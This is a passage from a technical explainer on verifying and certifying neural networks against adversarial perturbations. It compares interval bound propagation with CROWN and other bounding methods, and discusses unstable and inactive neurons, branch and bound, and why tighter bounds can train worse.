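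Wide intervals can also cause neurons to be labelled unstable. The mean growth rates of the first four affine layers in the PGD network are 4.56, 11.88, 11.29 and 20.86. If each ReLU layer between them halves the mean radius, the intervals before the fourth ReLU have a radius of about 1,600ε, or 12.5 at 2/255. The same calculation gives about 24ε, or 0.19, for the IBP network. Batch normalisation tends to keep neuron values near a magnitude of 1, although learned scaling can change this. At that scale, a radius of 12.5 would cause nearly every neuron in the PGD network's fourth layer to be labelled unstable, whether or not it ever changes state.

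These two effects reinforce each other. When IBP labels a truly inactive neuron unstable, as it does with the third neuron of the sum network, the neuron passes on an interval that is too wide, which can make IBP mislabel more neurons in the next layer. Müller and colleagues found that unstable neurons in the PGD network were especially common in later layers, as we would expect if these errors build up from layer to layer.

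The PGD network's mean growth rate in its first layer is 4.56, compared with 0.64 for the IBP network. First-layer intervals are exact, so the PGD network's wider intervals reflect real sensitivity to the input rather than loose bounds. By minimising a single loss, IBP training makes early layers less sensitive, turns more neurons off and increases tightness. Comparing finished networks cannot separate the effects of these changes. Separating them requires holding the network fixed while changing the bounds, or training networks with a penalty on unstable neurons alone.

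The number of unstable neurons also has little practical advantage over IBP itself as a predictor. The same IBP forward pass labels the neurons and produces the output bounds, so the final interval is already available to anyone who has the labels. The true output range is harder to obtain, and the labels do not provide it.

### A better measure of width after the ReLU

The unstable count treats an upper bound of 0.01 like an upper bound of 10 and ignores active neurons. For one layer, a better statistic is

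S = sum of (u − l) over active neurons + sum of u over unstable neurons.

S is the total width after the ReLU, which is twice the sum of the output radii in Müller and colleagues' formula.

For example, two layers could each have 100 neurons whose intervals all have width 1 before the ReLU. The first layer has 30 active neurons and 2 unstable ones with upper bound u = 0.5, so the total width after the ReLU is S = 31. The second has 10 active neurons and 20 unstable ones with u = 0.1, so S = 12. The second layer has ten times as many unstable neurons, but its total width after the ReLU is less than half as large.

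Müller and colleagues' table gives shares but no widths, so S can only be estimated from it. If all intervals were equally wide before the ReLU, active neurons would contribute at least 95% of the width after it in the IBP network and at least 90% in the SABR network. In the PGD network, unstable neurons would contribute about two thirds if they kept half their width on average. Wide intervals are more likely to contain zero, so unstable neurons probably contribute more than these estimates suggest. Still, active neurons probably contribute most of the width in the certifiably trained networks, and the unstable count omits them.

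Like the average width, S depends on scale. Dividing S by the total width before the ReLU removes this dependence and gives the fraction of width that remains after clipping. Alternatively, multiplying each neuron's width by the sum of the absolute values of its outgoing weights and adding the results gives exactly the combined width of the next layer's intervals. This total also accounts for large weights that multiply inactive neurons.

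None of these versions measures error. S is the same whether the difference network subtracts or adds its two neurons, so tightness is still needed to measure how much of the width should have cancelled.

### Stability across many perturbations of one image

Some verification tasks involve thousands of related perturbations of one image, such as every way of changing a few pixels. Proof sharing is meant to save work by proving the result once for a large box of hidden-layer values, called a template. If a later perturbation's hidden-layer box fits inside the template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. A neuron that is unstable in any box the template covers is also unstable in the template, so the template becomes less precise when different perturbations make different neurons unstable.

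In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) measured jointly stable neurons, the share of a layer's neurons that are stable in at least a chosen percentage of the perturbations of the same image. They trained networks with seven fully connected layers of 200 neurons on digits and CIFAR-10, using six methods including ordinary training, PGD, SABR and TAPS. For each of 100 images per network, they tested 1,000 random choices of 1 to 30 pixels, every position of a 2 × 2 patch, and, for digits, small combined changes in rotation, contrast and brightness.

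They labelled neurons with DeepZ, which describes each neuron's value as a linear combination of shared error terms. Like the other linear methods, DeepZ loses precision only at unstable neurons, so the count of unstable neurons is a better indicator of precision loss in DeepZ than in IBP.

In most networks, the jointly stable share of the first layer fell quickly as the required percentage of perturbations rose, because different perturbations made different neurons unstable. It fell much less in later layers, where more perturbations also fitted inside the templates. The PGD-trained CNN7 seems to have the opposite pattern, with unstable neurons concentrated in later layers, but the measurements differ greatly. Das and colleagues used DeepZ and changed a few pixels or a small patch of the input to fully connected networks, while Müller and colleagues used IBP and let every input pixel of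 a convolutional network vary. In IBP, affine layers add error that can make more neurons look unstable in deeper layers.

No neuron in these experiments was stably active under one perturbation and stably inactive under another. A neuron was therefore jointly stable if and only if its interval never crossed zero.

High joint stability usually accompanied frequent template reuse, but not always. In the early layers of the CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary or PGD training, most neurons were jointly stable, yet few perturbations fitted inside the template. Das and colleagues suggest that the intervals varied too much between perturbations even when the labels agreed. For example, a neuron with the interval [1, 2] under one perturbation and [5, 9] under another is stably active under both, but a template built around the first interval may not contain the second.

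## Changing the bounding method on a fixed network

To separate the effects that training mixes together, one can verify the same trained network with both IBP and a tighter method. Only the bounds change, so any difference in the results reflects part of the precision that IBP loses on that network.

The share of images that IBP certifies can't exceed the share on which the network is truly robust, which can't exceed the share that withstands an attack. If the first and last figures are close, a better verifier can certify few additional images. But bounds can tighten considerably without raising certified accuracy, because an image is certified only when the lower bound on its margin (the correct logit minus the highest wrong one) is above zero. Some experiments therefore compare margins or losses instead.

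Researchers usually expect bounding methods to follow a clear order, but that order can reverse on IBP-trained networks. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* ranks IBP as the fastest and loosest, DeepPoly in the middle, and α-CROWN as the slowest and tightest. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) finds a consistent order on a fixed, ordinarily trained digit classifier, but notes that it is rarely possible to prove one relaxation strictly tighter than another.

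### Three verifiers on the same networks

Müller and colleagues trained a series of SABR networks with boxes between 1.25% and 100% of the full perturbation radius. They certified each network on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with IBP, DeepPoly and MN-BaB. MN-BaB is a complete verifier that combines joint relaxations of several neurons with branch and bound.

With the training box at 100%, which is IBP training, the three methods certified almost the same share of images. As the box shrank, IBP's share fell quickly, even though training had used interval bounds, and DeepPoly's fell more slowly. MN-BaB's share rose at first, because the networks became more accurate, and fell only when the boxes were too small to keep the networks verifiable. The pattern was the same at both perturbation radii and stronger in a narrower network.

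DeepPoly loses precision only on unstable neurons. Moving from IBP to DeepPoly therefore recovers the precision IBP loses by ignoring cancellation between paths through active neurons, and any image that only MN-BaB can certify must be hard for DeepPoly because of unstable neurons. Müller and colleagues suggest that the more accurate networks rely on interactions between neurons that only MN-BaB captures. MN-BaB differs from DeepPoly in both its joint relaxations and its splitting, and the experiment doesn't show which matters more.

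Among the benchmark networks of Mao and colleagues, at a perturbation radius of 2/255, a complete verifier certifies 1.8 percentage points more images than IBP on the IBP-trained network, 51.5 points more on the SABR network and 63.8 points more on the MTL-IBP network.

At 8/255, Müller and colleagues ran the complete verifier MN-BaB on a network that others had trained with IBP and published. The published certified accuracy, computed with IBP bounds, is 34.97%. MN-BaB raises it to 35.30%, which is 33 more of the 10,000 test images. Since 35.43% of the images withstand an attack, at most 13 others could still be robust.

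A similar comparison for CROWN-IBP training is less reliable. Certified accuracy at 2/255 rises from 54.0% to 58.2% with MN-BaB, but the two figures may come from different weights, because the published network did not reproduce the accuracy its developers had reported. The increase also doesn't measure the step from IBP to MN-BaB, because the older figure, from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), was computed with bounds tighter than IBP's. Mixing verifiers in this way can distort comparisons between training methods. Mao and colleagues found that the advantage of newer methods shrinks considerably when the older ones get an equally strong verifier, a fair training schedule and proper tuning.

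Losses show the same contrast as certified accuracy. DeepPoly gave a much lower worst-case loss than IBP on Müller and colleagues' SABR network, but no improvement on their IBP-trained network. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022) explains that networks trained directly on upper bounds of the loss typically gain little from a verifier more accurate than the one used in training.

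### When CROWN is looser than IBP

Zhang and colleagues found that a method that usually gives tighter bounds than IBP can do much worse than IBP on networks trained with IBP. They trained four-layer convolutional networks with IBP and verified each one with IBP, CROWN, and the convex adversarial polytope (CAP), an older linear method. The table gives the verified errors, where lower is better.

| Dataset and radius | IBP | CROWN | CAP |
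|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
| Digits, 0.2 | 7.37% | 24.17% | 45.37% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
| Digits, 0.4 | 16.76% | 99.57% | 99.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% | 62.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% | 91.44% |

CROWN can give a looser lower bound than IBP because of the lower line it draws for an unstable neuron. For example, if the pre-activation z lies in [−1, 2], the upper bound u = 2 is larger than |l| = 1, so CROWN's standard rule chooses y ≥ z. At z = −1 this line allows an output of −1, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. IBP clips the interval to [0, 2].

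Suppose the next neuron computes ReLU(z) + 0.5. Its true range is [0.5, 2.5], and IBP computes this range exactly. CROWN gives [−0.5, 2.5] and labels the neuron unstable, although it is always active. CROWN can therefore label more neurons unstable than IBP does on the same network, and each wrong label adds another loose relaxation to the bounds on later layers.

CAP's lower line is parallel to the chord (the upper side of the triangle relaxation), so it drops below zero at every unstable neuron. CROWN's lower line drops below zero only where u exceeds |l|. If most unstable neurons in an IBP-trained network have negative centres (u < |l|), this would explain why CAP does worse than CROWN in every row.

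Keeping the link between y and z helps when later layers contain terms that cancel. An IBP-trained network has few such terms, so CROWN gives up the clipping at zero for little benefit.

### Choosing lines that are never worse than the box

*Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows how to avoid the problem. The paper proves that IBP is a special case of CROWN, because CROWN returns exactly the IBP bounds if it bounds each ReLU below by the constant ReLU(l) and above by the constant ReLU(u). By an earlier result, moving a bounding line closer to the ReLU at every point of the interval never loosens CROWN's final bounds. CROWN is therefore at least as tight as IBP if each of its lines is, over the whole interval, at least as close to the ReLU as the corresponding IBP constant.

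The chord satisfies this condition because it never rises above u. IBP's lower bound for an unstable neuron is the constant 0, so the new lower line must not fall below 0 anywhere in the interval. It must also not rise above the ReLU, which is 0 for every negative z, so the only possible line is y = 0. Lyu and colleagues' "tight strategy" therefore uses the chord as the upper line and y = 0 as the lower line for unstable neurons, and the exact line for stable ones.

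With these lines, they prove a ranking of the methods by tightness that holds for any network. The ranking includes a variant of CROWN they call LBP, which takes less computation. It carries two linear functions of the input forward for each neuron instead of substituting back through all the layers. CROWN-LBP works like CROWN-IBP but uses LBP for the hidden layers. LBP and CROWN-IBP are always at least as tight as IBP, CROWN-LBP is at least as tight as both of them, and full CROWN is at least as tight as CROWN-LBP.

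The standard rule gives no such guarantee, because a tighter input interval can lead it to a line that gives a looser output bound. With input bounds of [−2, 1.9], the rule uses y ≥ 0, so the output's lower bound is 0. If a tighter method raises the input's lower bound to −1, the rule switches to y ≥ z and the output's lower bound drops to −1.

Lyu and colleagues tested both strategies on a large CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP at 8.8/255 and verified at 8/255.

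| Method | Verified error, standard rule | Mean margin bound, standard rule | Verified error, tight strategy | Mean margin bound, tight strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 70.10% | 2.1252 | 70.10% | 2.1252 |
| CROWN-IBP | 85.66% | −12.016 | 70.01% | 2.1520 |
| LBP | 100% | −245,860 | 70.05% | 2.1278 |
| CROWN-LBP | 99.99% | −151,630 | 69.98% | 2.1521 |

The tight strategy removes the failure, but it improves on IBP by at most 0.12 percentage points and raises the average margin bound by 1.3%. The paper reports a sample of 100 images, but errors such as 69.98% require many more, so the 100 probably applies only to the margins. Full CROWN is missing because it needed more than the GPU's 12 GB of memory.

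Lyu and colleagues attribute the small gain to inactive neurons, which make up most of the network and for which every method uses the same line, y = 0. This explanation leaves out the active neurons, for which CROWN keeps the dependence on z and IBP does not. The high tightness measured in other IBP-trained networks suggests that there is little cancellation left to recover from active neurons.

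In an ordinarily trained digit classifier, by contrast, they found that more than 95% of neurons were unstable and that LBP and CROWN bounds were several orders of magnitude tighter than IBP's. The standard rule also usually gave tighter bounds than the tight strategy on this network. The difference network ReLU(x + b) − ReLU(x + b) illustrates one reason. At b = 0.9, the standard rule gives an output width of 0.2. With the lower bound y ≥ 0, the x terms no longer cancel, and the width is 3.8, the same as IBP's.

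α-CROWN's adjustable lower slopes avoid a fixed choice. Setting them all to 0 gives the tight strategy, so the best slopes are never worse than IBP, but gradient descent may not find them. A verifier can also compute both sets of bounds and keep the higher lower bound and the lower upper bound for each neuron, since both are valid. LeCates and Wu include a test in their software that CROWN is at least as tight as IBP on every test case. The neuron with bounds [−1, 2] shows that a plain CROWN implementation would fail this test on some networks.

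The theorem applies only when both methods bound the same network. For IBP training on digits at a radius of 0.4, Lyu and colleagues report a verified error of 14.80% with IBP and 16.13% with CROWN-LBP. These figures don't contradict the theorem because the first comes from an earlier paper and the second from a network they retrained.

### Cheap bounds first

Full CROWN is expensive because it makes a separate pass back to the input for every hidden layer. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a leading verifier, calls this the simplest and tightest of several ways to obtain the hidden neurons' intervals. CROWN-IBP takes a cheaper route:

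1. IBP runs forward through the network and gives every hidden neuron an interval.
2. The intervals determine each neuron's lines, which are exact for stable neurons.
3. Starting from the difference between the correct logit and a wrong one, the method replaces each ReLU output by its lower line if its coefficient is positive and by its upper line if it is negative.
4. It merges the result with the previous layer's weights and repeats the replacement until only the input remains.
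5. It inserts the ends of the input intervals.

Zhang and colleagues compare the costs for a network with L layers of n neurons. CROWN-IBP's backward pass costs about as much as one ordinary forward pass per output class, while full CROWN costs about L × n forward passes. With five layers of 1,000 neurons and ten classes, that is roughly 10 against 5,000. GPUs can do much of this work in parallel, so measured times differ less. Lyu and colleagues recorded these averages per image on the digit classifier:

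| Method | Bounds for hidden layers | Bounds for the output | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | intervals | intervals | 0.006 |
| CROWN-IBP | intervals | full substitution | 0.011 |
| LBP | linear functions carried forward | linear functions carried forward | 0.027 |
| CROWN-LBP | linear functions carried forward | full substitution | 0.032 |
| CROWN | full substitution | full substitution | 0.25 |

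On the large CIFAR-10 network, full CROWN took about half an hour per image on an ordinary processor. In Müller and colleagues' experiments, MN-BaB took about 28 hours for the CIFAR-10 test set, an average of 10 seconds per image on a GPU. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) reports that even IBP, when run in auto_LiRPA, the library behind the leading verifiers, took 8 to 11 times as long as two plain forward passes that gave the same bounds. The measurements don't separate the library's overhead from the time needed to compute the bounds.

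In its slower mode, LeCates and Wu's program Luna recomputes bounds only for the neurons that were unstable under IBP. It skips a hidden layer if the layer has no unstable neurons or if IBP is already exact there, as in the first affine layer.

The number of unstable neurons therefore affects how much computation the bounds take. If the shares of unstable neurons that Müller and colleagues measured in CNN7 apply to neurons overall, IBP leaves roughly 2,700 neurons for the second stage in an IBP-trained network and 150,000 in a PGD-trained one.

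Two implementations of nominally the same bounding method can also differ in speed and tightness. LeCates and Wu ran α-CROWN in Luna and in auto_LiRPA on 11 sets of problems from the 2025 verification competition, with 20 optimisation steps in both. On the CIFAR-100 networks, which have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, Luna took 13.3 seconds per problem on a GPU and auto_LiRPA took 25.4. Both gave an average output width of 4.23. On a set of small controller networks, Luna's bounds were about 10% narrower.

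### Unstable neurons and search effort

Branch and bound also has to check at most 2ᵁ cases, where U is the number of unstable neurons. Splitting a neuron removes its relaxation error, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains, so the network is linear in each case once the verifier has split all U neurons. U does not limit the width of the IBP box in this way.

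In the difference network, a larger IBP width does not mean that a verifier needs more cases to get the exact answer. The width is largest at b = 2, where the verifier needs only one case. At both b = 0.9 and b = −0.9 it needs at most four, although the width is 19 times as large at 0.9.

The search is often far smaller than the worst case. The two neurons in this network are identical, so they are always both on or both off. Once the verifier has assumed that the first is on, x must be at least −b. If it recomputes the second neuron's interval under this condition, it finds that the second is on too, so it needs to check only two cases. *Learning to Split* (2025) describes this as a major source of speed, because the verifier need not branch on any neuron it finds to be stable within a subproblem.

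Recomputing the intervals takes time, however, so many verifiers calculate hidden-layer bounds once and keep them. De Palma and colleagues, for example, computed theirs with α-CROWN and never updated them after a split. In the difference network, such a verifier would still treat the second neuron as unstable and might have to examine all four cases, even though no input can produce two of them.

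*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses each split to shrink the input box. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both range over [−1, 1], and one branch assumes that x₁ + x₂ + 1 is at most 0. Since x₂ is at least −1, x₁ can be at most 0, and the same holds for x₂. The box shrinks to a quarter of its area, and the verifier re-evaluates its stored linear bounds on the smaller box. In an example with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while propagating new bounds can take 10 seconds. The method cut the number of subproblems by as much as 96% on some problems, and it is now part of the verifier that won the 2025 competition.

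The order of the splits also matters. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* notes that splitting a well-chosen neuron brings the solver much closer to an answer than splitting a poorly chosen one. A verifier also drops a branch as soon as its bounds prove the property. Without such shortcuts, complete verification of networks like the MTL-IBP one would be infeasible. The 1.5% of that network's neurons that changed state in random samples are truly unstable. In a network of CNN7's size, that is roughly 3,500 neurons, with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive states, yet the complete verifier certified 64.41% of the images.

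## How training on interval bounds makes neurons inactive

Networks trained on interval bounds have few unstable neurons, but most of their neurons are inactive. IBP makes no error on an inactive neuron, whose output is exactly 0, so gradient descent can lower an interval loss by pushing neurons' inputs below zero. Shi and colleagues identify this drift as one of two reasons why IBP training is slow and unstable. The other is the growth of interval widths at initialisation.

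### The pressure on an unstable neuron

An unstable neuron has the output interval [0, u]. Lowering u slightly shrinks this interval, and shrinking a layer's input intervals never widens its output intervals, so the IBP bound on the margin of the correct class improves or stays the same. The lower bound l has zero gradient while it is negative, because the ReLU replaces it with 0. For that image, the IBP loss can therefore only push u down, by moving the interval [l, u] downwards or by narrowing it.

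For example, suppose a neuron in the last hidden layer has the interval [−0.1, 1.9] before the ReLU and the value 0.9 on the unperturbed image. If it supports the correct class with weight 1, it adds 0.9 to the ordinary margin but nothing to the IBP bound on the margin. If it opposes the correct class with weight −1, it subtracts 0.9 from the ordinary margin and 1.9 from the bound. Moving the supporting neuron's interval up to [0.1, 2.1] would add 0.1 to the bound, but the gradient of the bound with respect to the lower limit l is zero at l = −0.1. Once the neuron is active, raising l increases the bound and so reduces the loss.

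According to Shi and colleagues, almost all neurons are unstable at the start of training and most later become active or inactive, so the downward pressure first acts on nearly the whole network. The ordinary loss, which Gowal and colleagues mixed into the objective, opposes this pressure by rewarding neurons that help to classify the unperturbed image. The pressure is also opposed because a neuron has the same weights for every image, and one that is unstable on this image may be active and useful on another. The drift toward inactivity is stronger when the warm-up, the phase in which ε rises from 0 to its target, is shorter.

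### What inactive neurons cost

*Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu et al.) describes two drawbacks of inactive neurons. A neuron that is inactive on an image passes back no gradient from either the ordinary loss or the IBP loss, so that image cannot help reactivate it. Also, if most values in the middle layers are 0, the network can represent fewer functions.

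In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, CNN7 classifies 91.27% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly after ordinary training, 78.71% after PGD training at 8/255 and 48.51% after IBP training at 8/255. Inactive neurons are one possible cause of the low accuracy after IBP training. Another is that an interval loss also penalizes any real sensitivity to the input.

If inactive neurons use up capacity, wider networks should perform better, and they do. Mao and colleagues used interval bounds to train versions of CNN7 with 0.5 to 16 times the usual width. They describe the gains from extra width as comparable to several years of progress in training methods. Extra width also helps ordinary networks, so this is weak evidence that inactive neurons use up capacity.

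The share of inactive neurons is an average over images, so it overstates how much of the network is unused. A neuron that is inactive on 90% of images may be detecting one of ten classes. Only a neuron that is inactive on every image is useless. The share also does not predict accuracy across methods, as the TAPS and MTL-IBP networks for handwritten digits showed.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation subtracts a layer's mean (centring) and divides by its standard deviation (scaling), then applies a learned scale and shift. In certified training, the mean and standard deviation are computed from the unperturbed images, and IBP applies the same operations to both ends of each interval. Earlier IBP work used batch normalisation in some layers or none. Shi and colleagues added it to every layer and tested centring and scaling separately, training CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Training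 took 160 epochs (passes through the data), with one at ε = 0, 80 of warm-up and 79 at the full radius. The unstable share below is calculated by subtracting the other two shares from 100%.

| Centring | Scaling | Active | Inactive | Unstable | Error on unaltered images | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 7.37% | 90.57% | 2.06% | 57.36% | 69.91% |
| yes | no | 13.48% | 84.73% | 1.79% | 55.36% | 68.07% |
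| no | yes | 16.94% | 80.40% | 2.66% | 54.41% | 67.78% |
| yes | yes | 21.30% | 75.90% | 2.80% | 51.72% | 65.58% |

With both parts, the active share nearly triples and the verified error falls by 4.3 percentage points. The network with the lowest verified error also has the most unstable neurons, but the unstable share hardly varies, so counting unstable neurons would show almost none of these changes.

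Centring directly affects the balance between active and inactive neurons by moving the middle of a layer's intervals towards zero. Scaling has no such direct effect, because dividing both bounds by a positive number never moves either across zero. Yet scaling alone raised the active share more than centring alone did. Shi and colleagues conjecture that scaling makes optimisation easier, so training relies less on switching neurons off to reduce the loss.

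Batch normalisation changes the positions of the intervals, their widths relative to the values, and the course of optimisation. It also improves ordinary training, which has no interval loss. Because several things change at once, the results from the four networks don't establish that the extra active neurons lowered the verified error, only that the two occurred together.

### Penalties on width and imbalance

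Shi and colleagues also added two penalties during warm-up. The first discourages wide intervals. Let Δᵢ be the mean width before the ReLU in layer i, Δ₀ the mean width of the input intervals, m the number of hidden layers and τ a tolerance, which they set to 0.5. The penalty is

tightness penalty = (1/(τm)) · Σᵢ ReLU(τ − Δ₀/Δᵢ).

With τ = 0.5, a layer adds nothing until its intervals are on average more than twice as wide as the input's.

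The second penalty compares active and inactive neurons through the centres of their intervals. For each layer, α is the sum of the active neurons' centres divided by the sum of the inactive neurons' centres with the sign removed. The ratio β does the same with each centre's squared distance from the layer's mean centre. The penalty is

balancing penalty = (1/(τm)) · Σᵢ [ReLU(τ − min(αᵢ, 1/αᵢ)) + ReLU(τ − min(βᵢ, 1/βᵢ))],

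which is zero as long as both ratios lie between ½ and 2. Neither ratio counts neurons directly. A few strongly active neurons can balance many weakly inactive ones in α, though β then tends to be large. If all active neurons in a layer share one centre, all inactive ones share another and none is unstable, β equals the number of inactive neurons divided by the number of active ones.

Both penalties have the weight 0.5 · (1 − ε/target ε), so they fall to zero during warm-up, and the last 79 epochs use the interval loss alone. This may be one reason the finished network still has 3.6 inactive neurons for every active one.

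The ablation study adds or removes one component at a time and gives these mean verified errors over five runs, with standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.5 points.

| Components | 70 epochs | 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain IBP training | 70.18% | 69.43% |
| Batch normalisation after convolutions only | 71.12% | 69.21% |
| Batch normalisation in every layer | 69.88% | 67.01% |
| … and the new initialisation | 69.60% | 67.63% |
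| … and initialisation, tightness penalty | 68.96% | 66.74% |
| … and initialisation, balancing penalty | 69.38% | 66.46% |
| … and both penalties, without initialisation | 69.29% | 66.34% |
| … and all three | 68.81% | 65.58% |

At 160 epochs, most of the gain from batch normalisation came from adding it to the single hidden fully connected layer. That layer is so small that a change there would barely affect a network-wide count of neuron states. The initialisation didn't help on its own. Shi and colleagues suggest that it reduces the variance of the outputs, which may harm the early epochs, when ε is small and the training is close to ordinary.

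Adding the balancing penalty to the network with the new initialisation lowered the error by 1.17 points, and adding the tightness penalty lowered it by 0.89. Adding both lowered it by 2.05, almost exactly the sum. This is better evidence about cause than the batch normalisation table, because each comparison changes one term of the loss. But the ablation lists only errors, not neuron states, and the tightness penalty, which does not depend on which neurons are active, lowered the error nearly as much as the balancing penalty.

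The penalties also seem to need batch normalisation. The last row of the centring and scaling table has the same errors as the full method, so the other three networks in the table probably also used the initialisation and both penalties. Without batch normalisation, that combination had an error of 69.91%, no better than the 69.43% from plain IBP training. Shi and colleagues point out that a network without batch normalisation can satisfy the tightness penalty trivially by making all its outputs smaller.

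### CROWN-IBP and a second flat region

If neurons drift towards inactivity because IBP is exact only on inactive neurons, the drift should weaken when the training bounds are also exact on active ones. CROWN-IBP meets this condition because its final pass uses y = z for every active neuron. Shi and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP training left about 19% of CNN7's neurons active without any warm-up penalty. Adding the initialisation or the penalties made no significant difference, although batch normalisation still lowered verified error from 68.02% to 66.93%. These results support the explanation but don't isolate the effect of exactness on active neurons, because CROWN-IBP also gives tighter bounds and switches to pure IBP by the end of warm-up.

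Lyu and colleagues instead changed the activation function. Their parameterised ramp, ParamRamp, follows the ReLU up to a point r and is flat beyond it. In its simplest form it computes

min(max(0, z), r),

and training adjusts r separately for each neuron. A neuron whose whole interval lies above r outputs the constant r, so it passes on no width, just like an inactive one. Baader, Mirman and Vechev's approximation theorem uses the same kind of clip, built from two ReLUs. In an IBP-trained ParamRamp network, many neurons were still stuck at 0, but a considerable number were stuck at r instead. Those neurons still have no gradient through z, but r itself can change.

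Another option, LeakyReLU, gives negative inputs a small slope, here 0.01, so that some gradient always gets through. Testing both options helps separate the two drawbacks. The table gives verified errors on CIFAR-10, computed with IBP bounds.

| Activation | IBP training, 2/255 | IBP training, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP training, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP training, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 55.19% | 70.81% | 46.03% | 66.94% |
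| LeakyReLU | 52.02% | 69.05% | 46.68% | 68.54% |
| ParamRamp, no slope | 53.09% | 68.89% | 45.67% | 65.24% |
| ParamRamp, slope falling from 0.01 to 0 | 47.84% | 67.26% | 45.74% | 65.19% |

With IBP training, the gradient fix and the extra flat region each helped, and using both helped most. The gains were much smaller with CROWN-IBP training, where fewer neurons should need reactivating. LeakyReLU made the results worse.

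However, the ReLU figures come from earlier papers and are a weak baseline. Shi and colleagues' ReLU network with batch normalisation in every layer reached a verified error of 67.01% at 8/255 after 160 epochs. This is slightly better than the 67.26% that ParamRamp reached with IBP training after 3,200 epochs.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse

CROWN-IBP weakens the drift, but *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, by Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, finds that still tighter bounds train worse. They trained a three-layer convolutional network on handwritten digits at ε = 0.3 with each of five relaxations, and certified each resulting network with the relaxation used to train it. The precision score for each relaxation is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε on a separate, ordinarily trained network, so a higher score means a tighter relaxation.

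| Relaxation | Precision score | Certified accuracy after training | Where its bounds jump | Sensitivity to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | nowhere | low |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | l = 0 | low |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | u = \|l\| | high |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | nowhere | high |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | u = \|l\| | high |

hBox treats stable neurons exactly and gives unstable ones IBP's constant bounds. The CROWN-IBP here never switches to IBP during training. IBP also came first in five of the paper's six combinations of dataset and network. The exception was a fully connected network on pictures of clothing, where CROWN-IBP reached 41.1% and IBP 40.4%.

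hBox is provably at least as tight as IBP on every network. The best weights for hBox must therefore certify at least as many images as the best weights for IBP, yet training with hBox certified fewer. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that gradient descent finds worse weights for the tighter methods, and they offer two reasons.

#### Jumps in the bounds

A bound may jump when a small change in the weights moves l or u. IBP's output bounds, max(0, l) and max(0, u), do not jump when l or u crosses zero. DeepZ bounds an unstable neuron by two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). As l rises to zero, the slope goes to 1 and both lines merge into y = z. As u falls to zero, the slope goes to 0 and they merge into y = 0. The bounds therefore match those of a stable neuron in both limits.

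hBox jumps at l = 0, where it switches from the constants 0 and u to y = z. In the difference network ReLU(x + b) − ReLU(x + b), its lower output bound approaches −2 as b rises towards 1 and then becomes 0 at b = 1. IBP's stays at −2.

CROWN's lower bound jumps in the middle of a neuron's unstable range, at u = |l|, where the neuron's lower line switches from y ≥ 0 to y ≥ z. It doesn't jump where the neuron changes state. For the output ReLU(x + b) + 1, with x between −1 and 1, CROWN's lower bound is 1 when b is just below 0 and close to 0 when b is just above it. The true minimum is 1 on both sides. The gradient on one side of the jump doesn't reflect the bound on the other side, so a training step can land in a region from which the optimiser doesn't recover.

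In measurements during training, most jumps in the hBox loss came early, when many neurons were changing state. The CROWN loss had more jumps because more neurons remained unstable. The number of unstable neurons therefore also matters when training with CROWN, since the loss may jump at each one.

#### Sensitivity to the weights

Jovanović and colleagues also shift the first layer's weights by a distance δ along the gradient and examine how complicated the output bounds are as functions of δ. IBP only adds, multiplies by fixed weights and clips, so its bounds are piecewise linear in δ. In DeepZ and CROWN, the numerator and denominator of the chord's slope u/(u − l) both depend on δ, and each later layer combines many such ratios. The degree of the resulting rational function can reach 2 · 3ᴮ · Mᴮ⁺¹, where M is the number of neurons per layer and B is the number of affine layers minus 2.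 With five affine layers of 100 neurons, that is 5.4 billion, compared with 1 for IBP.

This is a worst case, and a function of very high degree can still look simple over the range that matters. But the paper also plots a case where DeepZ's bound is tighter than IBP's at every δ. In that case, gradient descent on DeepZ's bound stops at a poor local optimum, while gradient descent on IBP's bound reaches a better value.

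#### Loosening IBP on purpose

Jovanović and colleagues tested the effect of looser bounds by widening every IBP interval by ω at each end before each ReLU, which keeps the bounds continuous. In the digit experiment, certified accuracy fell from 86.8% to 80.0% at ω = 1 and 73.4% at ω = 2. They then widened the intervals by a varying amount between 0 and ω instead, which makes the bounds tighter but introduces jumps. At ω = 2, this raised accuracy from 73.4% to 78.3% when there were few jumps, but accuracy was only 68.0% with a hundred times as many jumps and 11.3%, the level of a useless classifier, with a thousand times as many. IBP thus succeeds in training despite its loose bounds, though the paper leaves open how much each property contributes in a given setting.

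### Tests of the explanation

If jumps and sensitivity cause the problem, smoothing the loss should let tighter bounds outperform looser ones. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) averaged the loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes jumps and flattens poor local optima. One version estimates the direction of improvement from the losses of 256 perturbed networks, without computing gradients. They trained small three-layer networks and certified them all with the same complete verifier, MN-BaB. The table gives the networks' certified accuracies.

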